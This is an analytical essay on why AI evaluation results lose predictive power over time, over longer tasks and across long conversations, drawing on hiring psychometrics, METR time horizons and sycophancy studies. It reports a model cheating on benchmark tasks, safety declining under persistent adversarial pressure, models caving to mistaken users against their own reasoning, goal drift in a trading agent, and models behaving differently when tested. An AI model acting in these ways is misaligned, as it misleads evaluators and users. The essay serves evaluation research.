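
This may not matter to an employer, because a test can be very useful even when its validity coefficient is near zero. Suppose untested applicants would produce 50 units a day on average, and the people who passed the test start out producing between 50 and 70, with an average of 60. If they all drift to 60, test scores no longer correlate with output inside the firm, but the firm still gets ten more units a day per person than it would have without the test.

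Hulin and colleagues thought the idea plausible for pilot trainees or law students, who spend a lot of time together, but much less appealing for laboratory studies, where participants hardly interact and validity still falls. The law school results also count against it, because undergraduate grades kept their validity while the admission test lost it. If students had converged on the average of their class, both should have lost validity.

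### Why lower modern estimates are not decay

Recent estimates of how well ability tests predict job performance are far below older ones. Schmidt and Hunter's widely cited 1998 summary gave general cognitive ability a validity of 0.51. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job* (2023) puts it at 0.22, or 0.16 without statistical corrections, using 153 samples from this century with 40,740 people. These estimates come from different employees in different decades, so the difference does not show that validity declined over time within one group of workers.

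Most of the difference comes from a new analysis of the old data. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, explain how the overcorrection for range restriction came about. In a predictive study, researchers test applicants and later measure the performance of those who got the job. The scores of this group can cover a much narrower range than the whole pool's, so a large correction may be justified. In a concurrent study, researchers test current employees, most of whom the firm hired on other grounds, so the narrowing is usually small. About 80% of the studies in the meta-analyses were concurrent, but earlier reviewers applied the correction from the predictive studies to all of them.

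Sackett and colleagues put the validity for twentieth-century data at 0.31, which is 0.20 below the old estimate. The remaining 0.09 of the 0.29 gap between the old and new estimates is the difference between last century's studies and this century's. One hypothesis for this difference is that the old data came largely from manufacturing, where performance meant the quantity and quality of output, while employers now also count teamwork and helpfulness, which depend less on reasoning.

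The choice of performance measure can make that much difference. Cucina and Hayes (2023), replying to Sackett and colleagues, cite US Army data in which ability correlated 0.15 with a factor based on ratings but 0.65 with soldiering proficiency, after correction for range restriction. If a researcher used the proficiency measure in the first year and the ratings in the fifth, validity would appear to fall by 0.50 even if nothing else had changed. An AI developer could make the same mistake by grading a model's finished tasks in the month of release and counting user complaints six months later.

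Sackett and colleagues also distinguish maximum from typical performance. A soldier who repairs a radio while an observer scores him is probably doing his best. His average work over a year depends on his effort as well as his ability, so they expect ability to predict it less well. An evaluator who gives an agent generous limits on time and cost measures something like its maximum performance, and customers on a cheaper plan may get worse performance from the first day. That gap is an error in the original forecast, but an evaluator who first measures it six months later could easily mistake it for a decline in validity.

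Most of the evidence behind the well-known validity figures comes from concurrent studies, in which researchers test employees and rate their work at about the same time. That evidence can't show how long the scores stay valid.

### Which causes carry over to AI

*Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) proposes a profile of each system's tendencies as a remedy for static AI tests. The profile would be tied to a particular version and area of use, and evaluators would keep measuring it over time. The paper argues that a system may do well in a single exchange but badly in a long collaboration, because assumptions and expectations build up. This argument is conceptual and doesn't establish how quickly a profile goes out of date. The causes of declining validity in hiring research at least suggest what to look for.

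Changes in people, as a cause of declining validity, have no equivalent in a model with fixed weights and no memory, because time alone doesn't alter it as it does every employee. An agent that saves notes may also have fixed weights, but the skills and facts it can draw on grow with use, and two initially identical copies will come to differ if they work for different customers. Those skills and facts are close to what Alvares and Hulin meant by ability. A long context has a similar effect, but only until the session ends.

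Updates fit the comparison with people less well. Replacing a model's weights while keeping the product's name is more like replacing an employee. The correlation of 0.76 from Breit and colleagues is for the same people tested five years apart, so it gives no reason to expect a similar correlation between the scores of old and new versions.

Changing work has an equivalent in AI systems, since customers bring new and longer tasks. But the human evidence supports this less than it may seem to. In Ackerman's theory, the task stays the same, and practice makes the worker's performance depend less on reasoning and more on speed. A model without memory gains no practice from one invoice to the next, so this shift never happens. Farrell and McDaniel's findings are therefore poor evidence about such a model. College is a better comparison because the courses themselves change from year to year,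 although Dahlke and colleagues' result doesn't separate the effect of new courses from that of practice.

AI agents may have a rough counterpart to Murphy's maintenance stage that involves no learning. If every agent on the market completes routine bookkeeping 99% of the time, scores on a harder test that separates the agents will be of little use for predicting which one does the bookkeeping better. If customers then move on to unfamiliar work, on which the agents differ widely, the same scores could become useful again.

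The social explanation could apply to developers. A company whose model scores badly on some measure has a reason to fix that before the next version, while the company with the best score may work on something else. Old scores would then stop predicting which company's current model is best, even if all the models had improved. The explanation could also apply to agents that share notes, since each agent's mistakes and shortcuts become available to the others.

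The predictors with the highest validities in Sackett and colleagues' review tend to be specific to the job, such as structured interviews (0.42) and job knowledge tests (0.40), compared with 0.31 for general ability. By analogy, a benchmark made from a customer's own tasks should predict performance better than a general reasoning test. It may also go out of date sooner, because the customer may stop giving those tasks. The hiring figures can't show whether it does, because most of the studies had no delay between the test and the work.

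### Testing the comparison on a single agent

Evaluators can separate these causes more cleanly in AI systems than psychologists could in people, because they can copy an AI system. Suppose a company deploys an agent with fixed weights in January, and by June it fails more often. By then it has saved six months of notes, and users are giving it different tasks. An evaluator can run the same weights with and without the notes, on both January's tasks and June's.

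| | January's tasks | June's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No saved notes | 4% | 10% |
| Six months of notes | 6% | 15% |

Failures have risen by 11 percentage points, from 4% to 15%. The notes alone add 2 points and the new tasks alone add 6. The remaining 3 points appear only when the two are combined, perhaps because the agent applies habits from January to tasks they don't suit. The January test would detect none of this increase if repeated with a fresh copy of the agent, and only 2 points of it if repeated with the notes in place.

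If June's tasks instead gave 4% without the notes and 15% with them, the notes would be the cause, and clearing them might restore the original forecast. A developer who assumed from the college studies that changing work is always the main cause would be wrong. The comparison with employees suggests possible causes, but only runs like these can show which of them matters for a given agent.

In practice, the evaluator would have to save January's tasks, tools and instructions as well as the weights, and a website that the agent used in January may no longer exist. If the weights have also changed, she needs both versions, and the table doubles in size. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin describe the risk that developers may train later models on material similar to old test questions, so that scores go up because the test is familiar. A newer model may also recognise that it is being tested and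 behave differently.

### Where the comparison with employees breaks down

When an employer uses an imperfect test to hire a hundred people, the errors in its forecasts partly cancel out. Suppose the forecast for each person is typically off by 10 points in either direction, and the errors are independent. The forecast for the group's average is then typically off by only 1 point (10 / √100). The errors don't cancel out for a company that runs a hundred copies of one model. If the forecast for the model is 10 points too high, it is 10 points too high for every copy and for their average. The copies may come to behave differently as they save different notes, but the errors that come from their shared weights remain.

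A test with modest validity can therefore be good enough for hiring a workforce but too weak for releasing a model. Small declines in validity may also matter more, because if a model's copies turn out worse than expected, there are no better colleagues to make up for them.

Validity coefficients are also hard to apply because there are so few distinct AI systems. A developer with one model on the market can only correlate the forecast rates of different types of behaviour with their rates after release. That correlation may stay high simply because some types are much more common than others. If rude replies are a thousand times more common than dangerous chemical instructions in January, they will probably still be far more common in June, and the correlation will be strong even if the chemical instructions have become five times more frequent.

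## How success rates fall as tasks get longer

Evaluators don't have to wait for months to see how an agent copes with longer tasks. They can give it five-minute and five-hour tasks on the same day and compare the results. But long tests are hard to build, and customers may want something longer than the longest task in the test, so developers often have to extrapolate. How well that works depends on why agents fail at long tasks, and researchers don't agree on this. (Whether an agent's conduct also changes during a long run is a separate question from whether it finishes the task.)

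### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measurements come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task at which an agent has a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure with a suite of 170 tasks, which METR later expanded to 228. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score the results.

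METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to complete each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (If two people need one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours.) For tasks without reliable human times, it uses estimates. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

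ln[p / (1 − p)] = α − β log₂ t,

where p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes. More capable agents have a higher α, and β is the amount by which the log of the odds falls each time t doubles. When p is ½, the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people METR times are new to each task, as a freelancer would be, so two hours of work by an employee who already knows the project may count as a much longer task on METR's scale.

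Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes in early 2025, and GPT-5 had one of about 2 hours and 17 minutes later that year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the wide interval to the best models completing almost every task in the suite. That leaves too few failures to determine the task length at which a model would fail half the time.

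On May 8, 2026, METR warned that its task suite can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had raised the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but only five take 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Metavert also reports that METR couldn't settle on a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June because the model cheated on some tasks. The estimate is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR excludes those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

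*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on November 20. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, so the 16-hour limit applies to the older suite. Models did worse on the new tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, although they rated the newest models borderline acceptable. A long horizon on tasks that a program can score is therefore weak evidence of how well models do on long tasks that only an expert can judge.

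The horizons also depend on how long people are recorded as taking on the tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that a systematic error in those times, as large as the usual spread between people, would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon could really be 5 hours or 28. The rate at which horizons double across model generations hardly changed in any version of the analysis. Choices in the curve fitting also matter. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

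### If the risk of failure is constant

Suppose an agent completes 84% of one-hour tasks, and a customer wants to give it 16-hour tasks. The simplest forecast assumes that agents have a constant hazard rate, as Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*. This means that an agent that has not yet failed has the same chance of failing in the next minute of human working time throughout the task.

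Call the hazard rate h, and the chance that the agent has not failed by time t, S(t). In a very short time dt, the agent fails with probability h·dt if it has survived until then. So S falls by h·S·dt, which gives dS/dt = −hS and therefore S(t) = e^(−ht). If T is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, e^(−hT) = ½ and h = ln 2 / T. Substituting this gives

S(t) = 2^(−t/T).

T is a half-life, as in radioactive decay, and it equals METR's 50% horizon. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. If T is four hours, the chance of success is 84% at one hour, 71% at two, 50% at four and 6% at sixteen. If this model were right, an evaluator could measure the success rate at one task length and calculate it for all the others.

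A constant hazard would make sense if a long task consisted of many small ones, the agent had to get every one right, and it never recovered from a mistake. The model fitted METR's early data reasonably well. It predicts that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, and Ord considered the difference within the margin of error.

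Human performance fitted much less well. People in METR's data succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. With a half-life of 1.5 hours, 12 hours is eight half-lives, and success should have dropped to 0.4%. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, apparently because it halves the rate at each doubling of length where the model squares it.)

### Evidence that the hazard falls

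Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard rise or fall with task length. It adds one number, k, to Ord's formula:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^k).

The hazard at length t is then (k ln 2 / T) × (t/T)^(k−1). It is constant at ln 2 / T if k is 1, falls as tasks get longer if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1.

Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for humans. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted that the hazard probably isn't constant, mainly because k was below 1 for all the models. He puts the typical k for AI agents at about 0.6.

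The table shows what difference k makes for an agent, or a person, with a 50% horizon of four hours.

| Task length | k = 1 (constant hazard) | k = 0.6 (typical agent) | k = 0.37 (humans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half an hour | 92% | 82% | 73% |
| 1 hour | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |

A lower k means more failures on short tasks and fewer on long ones. The value of k matters even more when a forecast starts from a short-task score. If the agent in the earlier example completes 84% of one-hour tasks, it should complete about 40% of 16-hour tasks if k is 0.6, or 6% if the hazard is constant. A test result at a single task length can't show which forecast is right.

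Even with data at many task lengths, the shape of the curve is uncertain. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and METR's curve for another seven. The two curves are nearly identical between about 20% and 80% success but diverge at the extremes. According to Ord, the task length at which agents succeed 99% of the time is one-twentieth as long on the Weibull curve as on METR's. METR's data therefore provide almost no guidance for a customer who can accept only one failure in a hundred.

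Hamilton takes the low values of k as a sign that agents don't accumulate errors and "get better over time" during a task. The data can't support this because they record only whether the agent passed or failed each task, not when in the run it went wrong. The fitted hazard comes from comparing short tasks with different, longer ones. Hamilton also points out that these data don't separate a task's length from its difficulty.

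### Mixing easy and hard tasks

The hazard can appear to fall even if it is constant within every task, a possibility Ord mentioned in a 2025 footnote. Suppose a suite contains equal numbers of hard and easy tasks at each length, and the agent's half-life is 1 hour on the hard tasks and 16 hours on the easy ones.

On one-hour tasks, the agent succeeds at 50% of the hard kind and 96% of the easy kind, or 73% overall. On 16-hour tasks, it succeeds at almost none of the hard kind and 50% of the easy kind, or 25% overall. An evaluator who saw only the 73% overall rate and assumed a constant hazard would calculate a half-life of 2.2 hours and predict a success rate below 1% on 16-hour tasks.

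The pooled hazard starts at about 0.37 per hour, the average for the two kinds. At longer lengths nearly all successes come from the easy kind, so the hazard approaches 0.04. A Weibull curve through the two pooled success rates has a k of 0.53, a little below the typical value for AI agents. Mixed difficulty alone could therefore produce values like Hamilton's.

METR's suite mixes easy and hard tasks of the same length. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. If each of these tasks had a 50% chance of success, six runs on the same task would all have the same result only about 3% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian find the same pattern across 26 AI models. In 83% of cases, all of a model's runs on a task had the same result, while the standard curve predicts about 60% if the runs are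 independent.

The gap between humans and agents may have a similar explanation, because the human data also combine people with different levels of skill. Hamilton suggests that humans have a lower k because they correct their errors better, but the mix of skill levels would lower k even if nobody corrected any errors.

A company that gives an agent the same kind of job every day should therefore be wary of forecasts from a mixed suite, since its jobs may all be hard. It could test that kind of job at two lengths. In the example, the agent would complete 71% of hard half-hour jobs and 50% of hard one-hour jobs, and those two rates are enough to calculate the half-life of one hour.

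The time a task takes humans also doesn't track its difficulty for AI evenly. Nguyen and Fithian find that METR's tasks barely get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes, but get steadily harder after that. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The suite's longest tasks take about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer tasks should follow the same trend, so the suite has no data to support a forecast for a 300-hour task.

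### Failures within a run

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) measures length in dependent steps and varies it within four kinds of artificial task. The study covers 10,664 runs by nine models, most of them old by now. In one task, the agent follows a hidden chain of points and can't plan the route, because it learns the next point only by inspecting the current one. The table gives the success rates of five of the models on this task.

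| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |

Seven of the nine models succeeded in every run at two steps, and none succeeded in more than 33% of runs at sixteen. All the published rates are multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from only 15 runs. Current agents can complete far longer tasks, so the exact length at which these models' success rates collapsed is weak evidence about current agents. But the test shows that a perfect score on short tasks can be a poor guide to performance on longer ones. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5 72B were indistinguishable at two and four steps, but their success rates differed by 67 percentage points at eight.

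Mittal describes the decline with a geometric law, which is the constant-hazard model measured in steps. If an agent gets each step right with probability r, it completes H steps with probability r^H. Of three curve shapes, this one fit best for 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. On the chain task, though, the strongest models failed faster than the law predicts. Doubling the steps should square the success rate, so Qwen2.5 72B should have dropped from 87% at eight steps to 75% at sixteen, but it dropped to 13%. Llama 3.3 70B should have dropped from 67% to 44%, but it dropped to zero. These gaps are too large to be chance, even with 15 runs, and they suggest that the hazard on this task rises as the run continues.

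Mittal's main evidence for a rising hazard is weaker. Average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. But this average includes steps after the agent's first mistake, and Mittal finds that agents rarely recover from one. Suppose an agent has a constant 10% chance of making its first mistake at each of nine steps, and gets every step wrong from then on. Its average accuracy is 0.81 over the first three steps and 0.43 over the last three, although the hazard never changes. Measuring the hazard would require counting, at each step, only the runs with no earlier mistakes.

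A hazard that rises within runs is compatible with the falling hazard Hamilton finds, because Hamilton compares different tasks by how long they would take a person, while Mittal counts an agent's steps on one kind of task. Suppose the hazard rises within each of the two kinds of task in the mixed suite above, with k at 1.2 for both and half-lives still at 1 and 16 hours. A curve through the pooled success rates at task lengths of 1 and 16 hours has a k of about 0.55. An evaluator would see a falling hazard in the pooled results even though the hazard rose within both kinds of task.

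Mittal's projections for well-known benchmarks seem to involve the same mixing. The paper gives an average reliability per step of 0.61 and says the projections follow from this figure and the geometric law. They don't, because 0.61 raised to the number of steps is almost zero for every benchmark.

| Steps | Mittal's projection | 0.61 to the power of the steps | Average over unequal combinations |
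|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| 15 | 0.36 | 0.0006 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 0.00005 | 0.34 |
| 30 | 0.30 | below 0.000001 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.24 | practically 0 | 0.25 |

Mittal doesn't explain the difference. Most likely, Mittal calculated r^H separately for each combination of model and task and then took the average. The last column shows the same calculation for an invented set in which a quarter of the combinations never fail, a quarter have a reliability of 0.95 per step, and half have 0.25. Their average reliability is 0.61, and the results nearly match Mittal's. If this is the explanation, the 0.24 at a hundred steps means that about a quarter of the combinations would almost always succeed and the rest would almost always fail, not that a typical agent would succeed a quarter of the time.

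### Number of steps or length of context

An agent's context usually grows with every step, so failures on longer tasks could come from either the number of steps or the growing context. Mittal tried to separate these causes on three artificial tasks, such as tracking several account balances through a series of operations. In the ordinary version, the model received one operation per turn and kept the full history. In another version, the operations and number of turns were the same, but the scaffold kept only the current state and a window of recent history.

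Shortening the history made the decline steeper, though it should have helped if long contexts were the problem. Each doubling of the number of operations multiplied the odds of success by 0.64 with the full history and by 0.50 with the shortened one. At these rates, a model that succeeds 90% of the time on two operations would succeed on thirty-two operations 61% of the time with the full history and 36% with the shortened one.

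Mittal also put all the operations into a single message. Success was lower from the start but fell at about the same rate as in the ordinary version, so the back-and-forth of a conversation doesn't seem to cause the decline. Mittal concludes that the decline is caused by the number of steps rather than the length of the context.

The experiment doesn't fully support this conclusion. Shortening the history removes irrelevant text, but it can also remove information that the model needs, and that loss may outweigh any benefit from a shorter context. A direct test would keep the number of steps the same and add irrelevant text. The result is still a reason for caution about short evaluations, because a short test may end before the scaffold has to cut any older text, so the agent's success could decline more steeply on long tasks than any fit to the short ones would predict.

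### When longer tasks are not harder

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten open models on 396 tasks, which they divided into four groups by how long they estimated a person would need. Average success fell from 76% on tasks of up to 5 minutes to 60% on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes and 50% on tasks of 30 minutes to 2 hours. It did not fall further on longer tasks, where it was 52%.

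How far scores fell depended on the kind of work. On a score that gives credit for partly finished tasks, software engineering fell from 0.90 in the shortest group of tasks to 0.44 in the longest, while document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task of the same length. Reading takes people a long time, but an agent can open a long document in one step. A forecast based on how long software tasks take people will therefore be too pessimistic for some other kinds of work.

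Khanal and colleagues also claim that success falls faster than it would if the risk of failure were the same at every step. Qwen3 30B had a success rate of 75.8% on the shortest tasks. They raise this to the fourth power to predict a rate of 33% on tasks of 30 minutes to 2 hours, where the actual rate was 22%. But the fourth power is correct only if these tasks have four times as many steps, which is a rough guess. The same calculation for DeepSeek V3 gives 74%, but it scored 85%, so its success fell more slowly than predicted. The scaffold also stopped every run at a fixed number of steps, which may have caused some of the failures on long tasks.

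The study also included a second scaffold, which let the agent save notes that appeared in its context at every later turn. On tasks of 30 minutes or more, this scaffold lowered the partial-credit score for six of the ten models and made little difference for the other four. One possible reason is that writing notes uses up steps. An evaluation without such a memory may therefore overestimate the performance of a product that has one.

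The published success rates can also be used to calculate a validity coefficient for the shortest tasks. Across the ten models, success on these tasks correlates 0.93 with success on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, 0.88 with success on tasks of 30 minutes to 2 hours, and 0.91 with success on the longest tasks. This decline is much smaller than the average of 0.15 that Hulin and colleagues found in people. Success on the short tasks still ranked the models well, even though average success fell by 24 percentage points.

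The high correlations are largely due to two weak models that did badly at every length. A customer would more likely choose among the best four, which all scored between 93% and 95% on the shortest tasks, a range well within the margin of error. On the longest tasks, their scores ranged from 67% to 83%, and GLM-4.5 Air, which had the highest score on the shortest tasks, scored lowest of the four.

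## How conduct changes as context accumulates

A model with fixed weights can refuse a request at the start of a conversation and grant the same request an hour later. It produces each reply one token at a time, and the probability of every token depends on all the text in its context. The reply then stays in the context and affects the next one.

Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, a test of how models handle a user who keeps insisting on something false, write the reply at turn t as

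yₜ = M(u₁, y₁, u₂, y₂, …, uₜ),

where M is the fixed model, the u's are the user's messages and the y's are the model's replies. The developer's instructions and any tool results are also part of the input.

As a conversation grows, the instructions make up a smaller share of the input. Instructions of 500 tokens fill half of a 1,000-token context but only 0.5% of a 100,000-token one. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Li and colleagues in which models strayed from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. Li and colleagues suspected that the conversation gradually outweighs the instructions.

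A different explanation is that models tend to continue whatever pattern the context contains, including their own mistakes. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of giving an unsafe reply if its context contains no unsafe replies, and a 30% chance if it contains at least one. The chance of an unsafe reply is 2% at turn 1, 7% at turn 10, 20% at turn 50 and 26% at turn 100. A test of only the first turn would measure 2%, however often the developer repeated it.

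Longer conversations are more likely to contain a bad reply even if the model's conduct doesn't change. If a model has a constant 4% chance of misbehaving at each turn, 64% of 25-turn conversations will contain at least one bad reply (1 − 0.96²⁵). To show that conduct worsens during a conversation, researchers have to measure the same model's rate of misbehavior at each turn.

### Safety in long conversations

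OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT might at first correctly suggest a hotline to a user with suicidal thoughts but, after many messages, give an answer that violates its safeguards. OpenAI gave no figures for how often this happened.

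In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) measured the decline in three open-weight models. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing one of two harmful requests, and an automated classifier, Llama Guard 4, labelled every reply safe or unsafe. For short conversations, they had both sides write two alternative messages at every turn and followed every branch. For long ones, they sampled 2,500 conversations for each combination of model and request. They measure depth in messages from both sides, so depths 1, 11 and 101 are the model's 1st, 6th and 51st replies.

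| Model and request | Safe at 1st reply | Safe at 6th reply | Safe at 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, first request | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, first request | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Gemma-4-26B, first request | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, second request | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, second request | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, second request | 100% | 52% | 36% |

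These rates are calculated separately for each reply, so they show the same model getting worse. A first-turn test would have predicted the later rates very poorly. It would also have been little use for ranking the models, since all three scored 100% on the second request, and Llama, the best on the first request, was no longer the best by the 51st reply.

The average safe rate falls by 47 percentage points over the five replies after the first but by only 19 over the next 45, so a single figure for the loss per turn would be misleading. A straight line through the first six replies would reach zero by the twelfth.

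The simulated user's own messages generally became safer as the conversations went on. After about 15 to 20 exchanges, the classifier often labelled half or more of them safe, yet the replies kept getting less safe. If only the latest message mattered, the replies should have become safer too. Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier requests and concessions in the context keep affecting the replies. But a message like "What comes next?" can continue a harmful plan even though it looks harmless on its own, so the pressure may have fallen less than the labels indicate.

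Salmani and Lewis's reliance on one automated judge is a bigger weakness, because they did not check its labels against human ones. They note that an increasingly adversarial conversation may also affect the judge's scoring, so some of the apparent decline could come from the judge rather than the model. The experiment shows decline under persistent pressure, but it can't separate the effect of length from that of persistence because it had no control in which an equally long harmless conversation came before the harmful request.

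OpenAI has since tested its models on a new set of long conversations, chosen because models were likely to fail in them. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that the company's latest models stayed over 95% reliable in these conversations. This is evidence against an inevitable collapse, although the models, requests and judging all differ from those of Salmani and Lewis.

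OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training models to recognise risk that becomes clear only over several messages. In tests with long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so the 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The company still calls the problem a difficult, long-term challenge.

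### Agreement with a mistaken user

Models also tend to agree with users at the expense of the truth, which researchers call sycophancy. Tang and colleagues had a language model play a user who never accepts a correction and brings a new argument at every turn, for up to 25 turns. They ended a conversation early if the tested model endorsed the user's false claim without qualification, which they call a collapse. The table shows the running total of collapses for four commercial models on 100 questions that contain a factual error. The turn 1 figures are for models that never stated the correct fact.

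| Model | Turn 1 | By turn 5 | By turn 10 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2% | 25% | 45% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 42% | 62% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | 50% | 76% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 51% | 93% | 97% |

Running totals can only rise, so the increase alone doesn't show that the models became easier to sway. A better measure is the share of surviving conversations that collapse in each period. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, this share rose from 48% in turns 2–5 to 86% in turns 6–10, so its resistance probably did weaken. For Claude Sonnet 5, it fell from 34% in turns 6–10 to 7% in turns 21–25. The claims Claude gives up most easily drop out first, so this fall doesn't show that it became firmer. Similarly, an agent's hazard appears to fall in a mixed suite because the hard tasks drop out first.

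A five-turn test would have ranked the four models the same way as the 25-turn test, both on the questions containing factual errors and on a second set of 100 questions containing stereotypes. But it would have badly underestimated how often the models collapsed. On the stereotype questions, GPT-5.6 Terra's collapse rate was 0% by turn 5 and 20% by turn 25.

Three of these models also produce readable reasoning before they reply. In at least half of their collapses, that reasoning still contained the correct position, but the reply endorsed the false one. A test of whether the model has the right information would therefore have missed those cases.

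How the simulated user argues matters a lot as well. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% of conversations collapsed by turn 5 when the user adapted to each reply, compared with 20% when it followed a fixed script. *FIGS* (2026), a rival test, objects that these conversations are close to continuous cross-examination. Few people argue one point for 25 turns, so the figures are not estimates for ordinary long chats. (The judge was Claude Sonnet 5, itself one of the models tested. A human checked 100 of its verdicts and agreed with 88.)

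Other studies compare average results for single-turn and longer conversations, which doesn't show how conduct changes from turn to turn. In *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), models gave in to mistaken medical claims in 2.0% of single-turn trials and 8.7% of multi-turn trials when the user offered no evidence. When the user cited several fake sources, the figures were 3.1% and 5.7%. Fake evidence made models more likely to give in on a single turn but less likely to do so over several turns, so a single-turn test would have given the wrong direction for its effect in longer conversations.

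*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. On all but one of its datasets, spreading the pressure over several turns made the models' reasoning less sycophantic, not more. Longer conversations evidently don't make every model more agreeable on every kind of question.

### Instructions spread over several turns

Accuracy can fall even when nobody pressures the model. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split each of 600 ordinary instructions into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. They ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task. As a control, they also gave the models all the pieces in a single message.

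Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on coding tasks when given the original instructions, 96% when the instructions were split into pieces but sent in one message, and 68% when the pieces were spread over several turns. Across all models and tasks, spreading the instructions over turns lowered scores by an average of 39%. The models could still do well, as the score in the best tenth of runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between the best and worst runs on the same instruction more than doubled.

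This loss mostly happens at once rather than gradually. In a smaller experiment, Laban and Hayashi split 31 instructions into two to eight pieces and found that two pieces were enough to cause the loss, while more made little difference. A two-turn test would therefore have caught most of the loss, which no single-turn test could detect.

Single-turn scores predicted multi-turn scores better for some tasks than for others. Across the 15 models, the published single-turn and multi-turn scores have a correlation of 0.97 for coding but only 0.68 for tasks that require calling software functions. Excluding one very weak model lowers the function-calling correlation to 0.38. Command A and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored about 98% on the function-calling tasks in a single turn, but scored 72% and 36% respectively when the instructions were spread over several turns.

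The models often answered before they had all the information and then relied too heavily on their own wrong answers. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o, now an old model, scored 91% when it got all the information in one message. It scored 77% when it got the information over several messages and the user then repeated everything at the end. The final message contained all the necessary information, so most of the 14-point difference presumably comes from the earlier conversation. Starting a new chat with a full summary should therefore work better than repeating the instructions in the old one.

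That advice applies to a user who has all the requirements at hand. An agent in the middle of a task may do worse with a shortened history, as the models did in Mittal's experiment.

### Goal drift in agents

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from the goal it was given. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied it in a stock-trading simulation. The agent's instructions gave it one goal, such as maximising profit, while emails and news articles pushed it towards another, such as cutting emissions. The drift score compares how much of its budget the agent invested in line with its goal when it was under this pressure and when it wasn't. The score runs from 0 (no drift) to 1.

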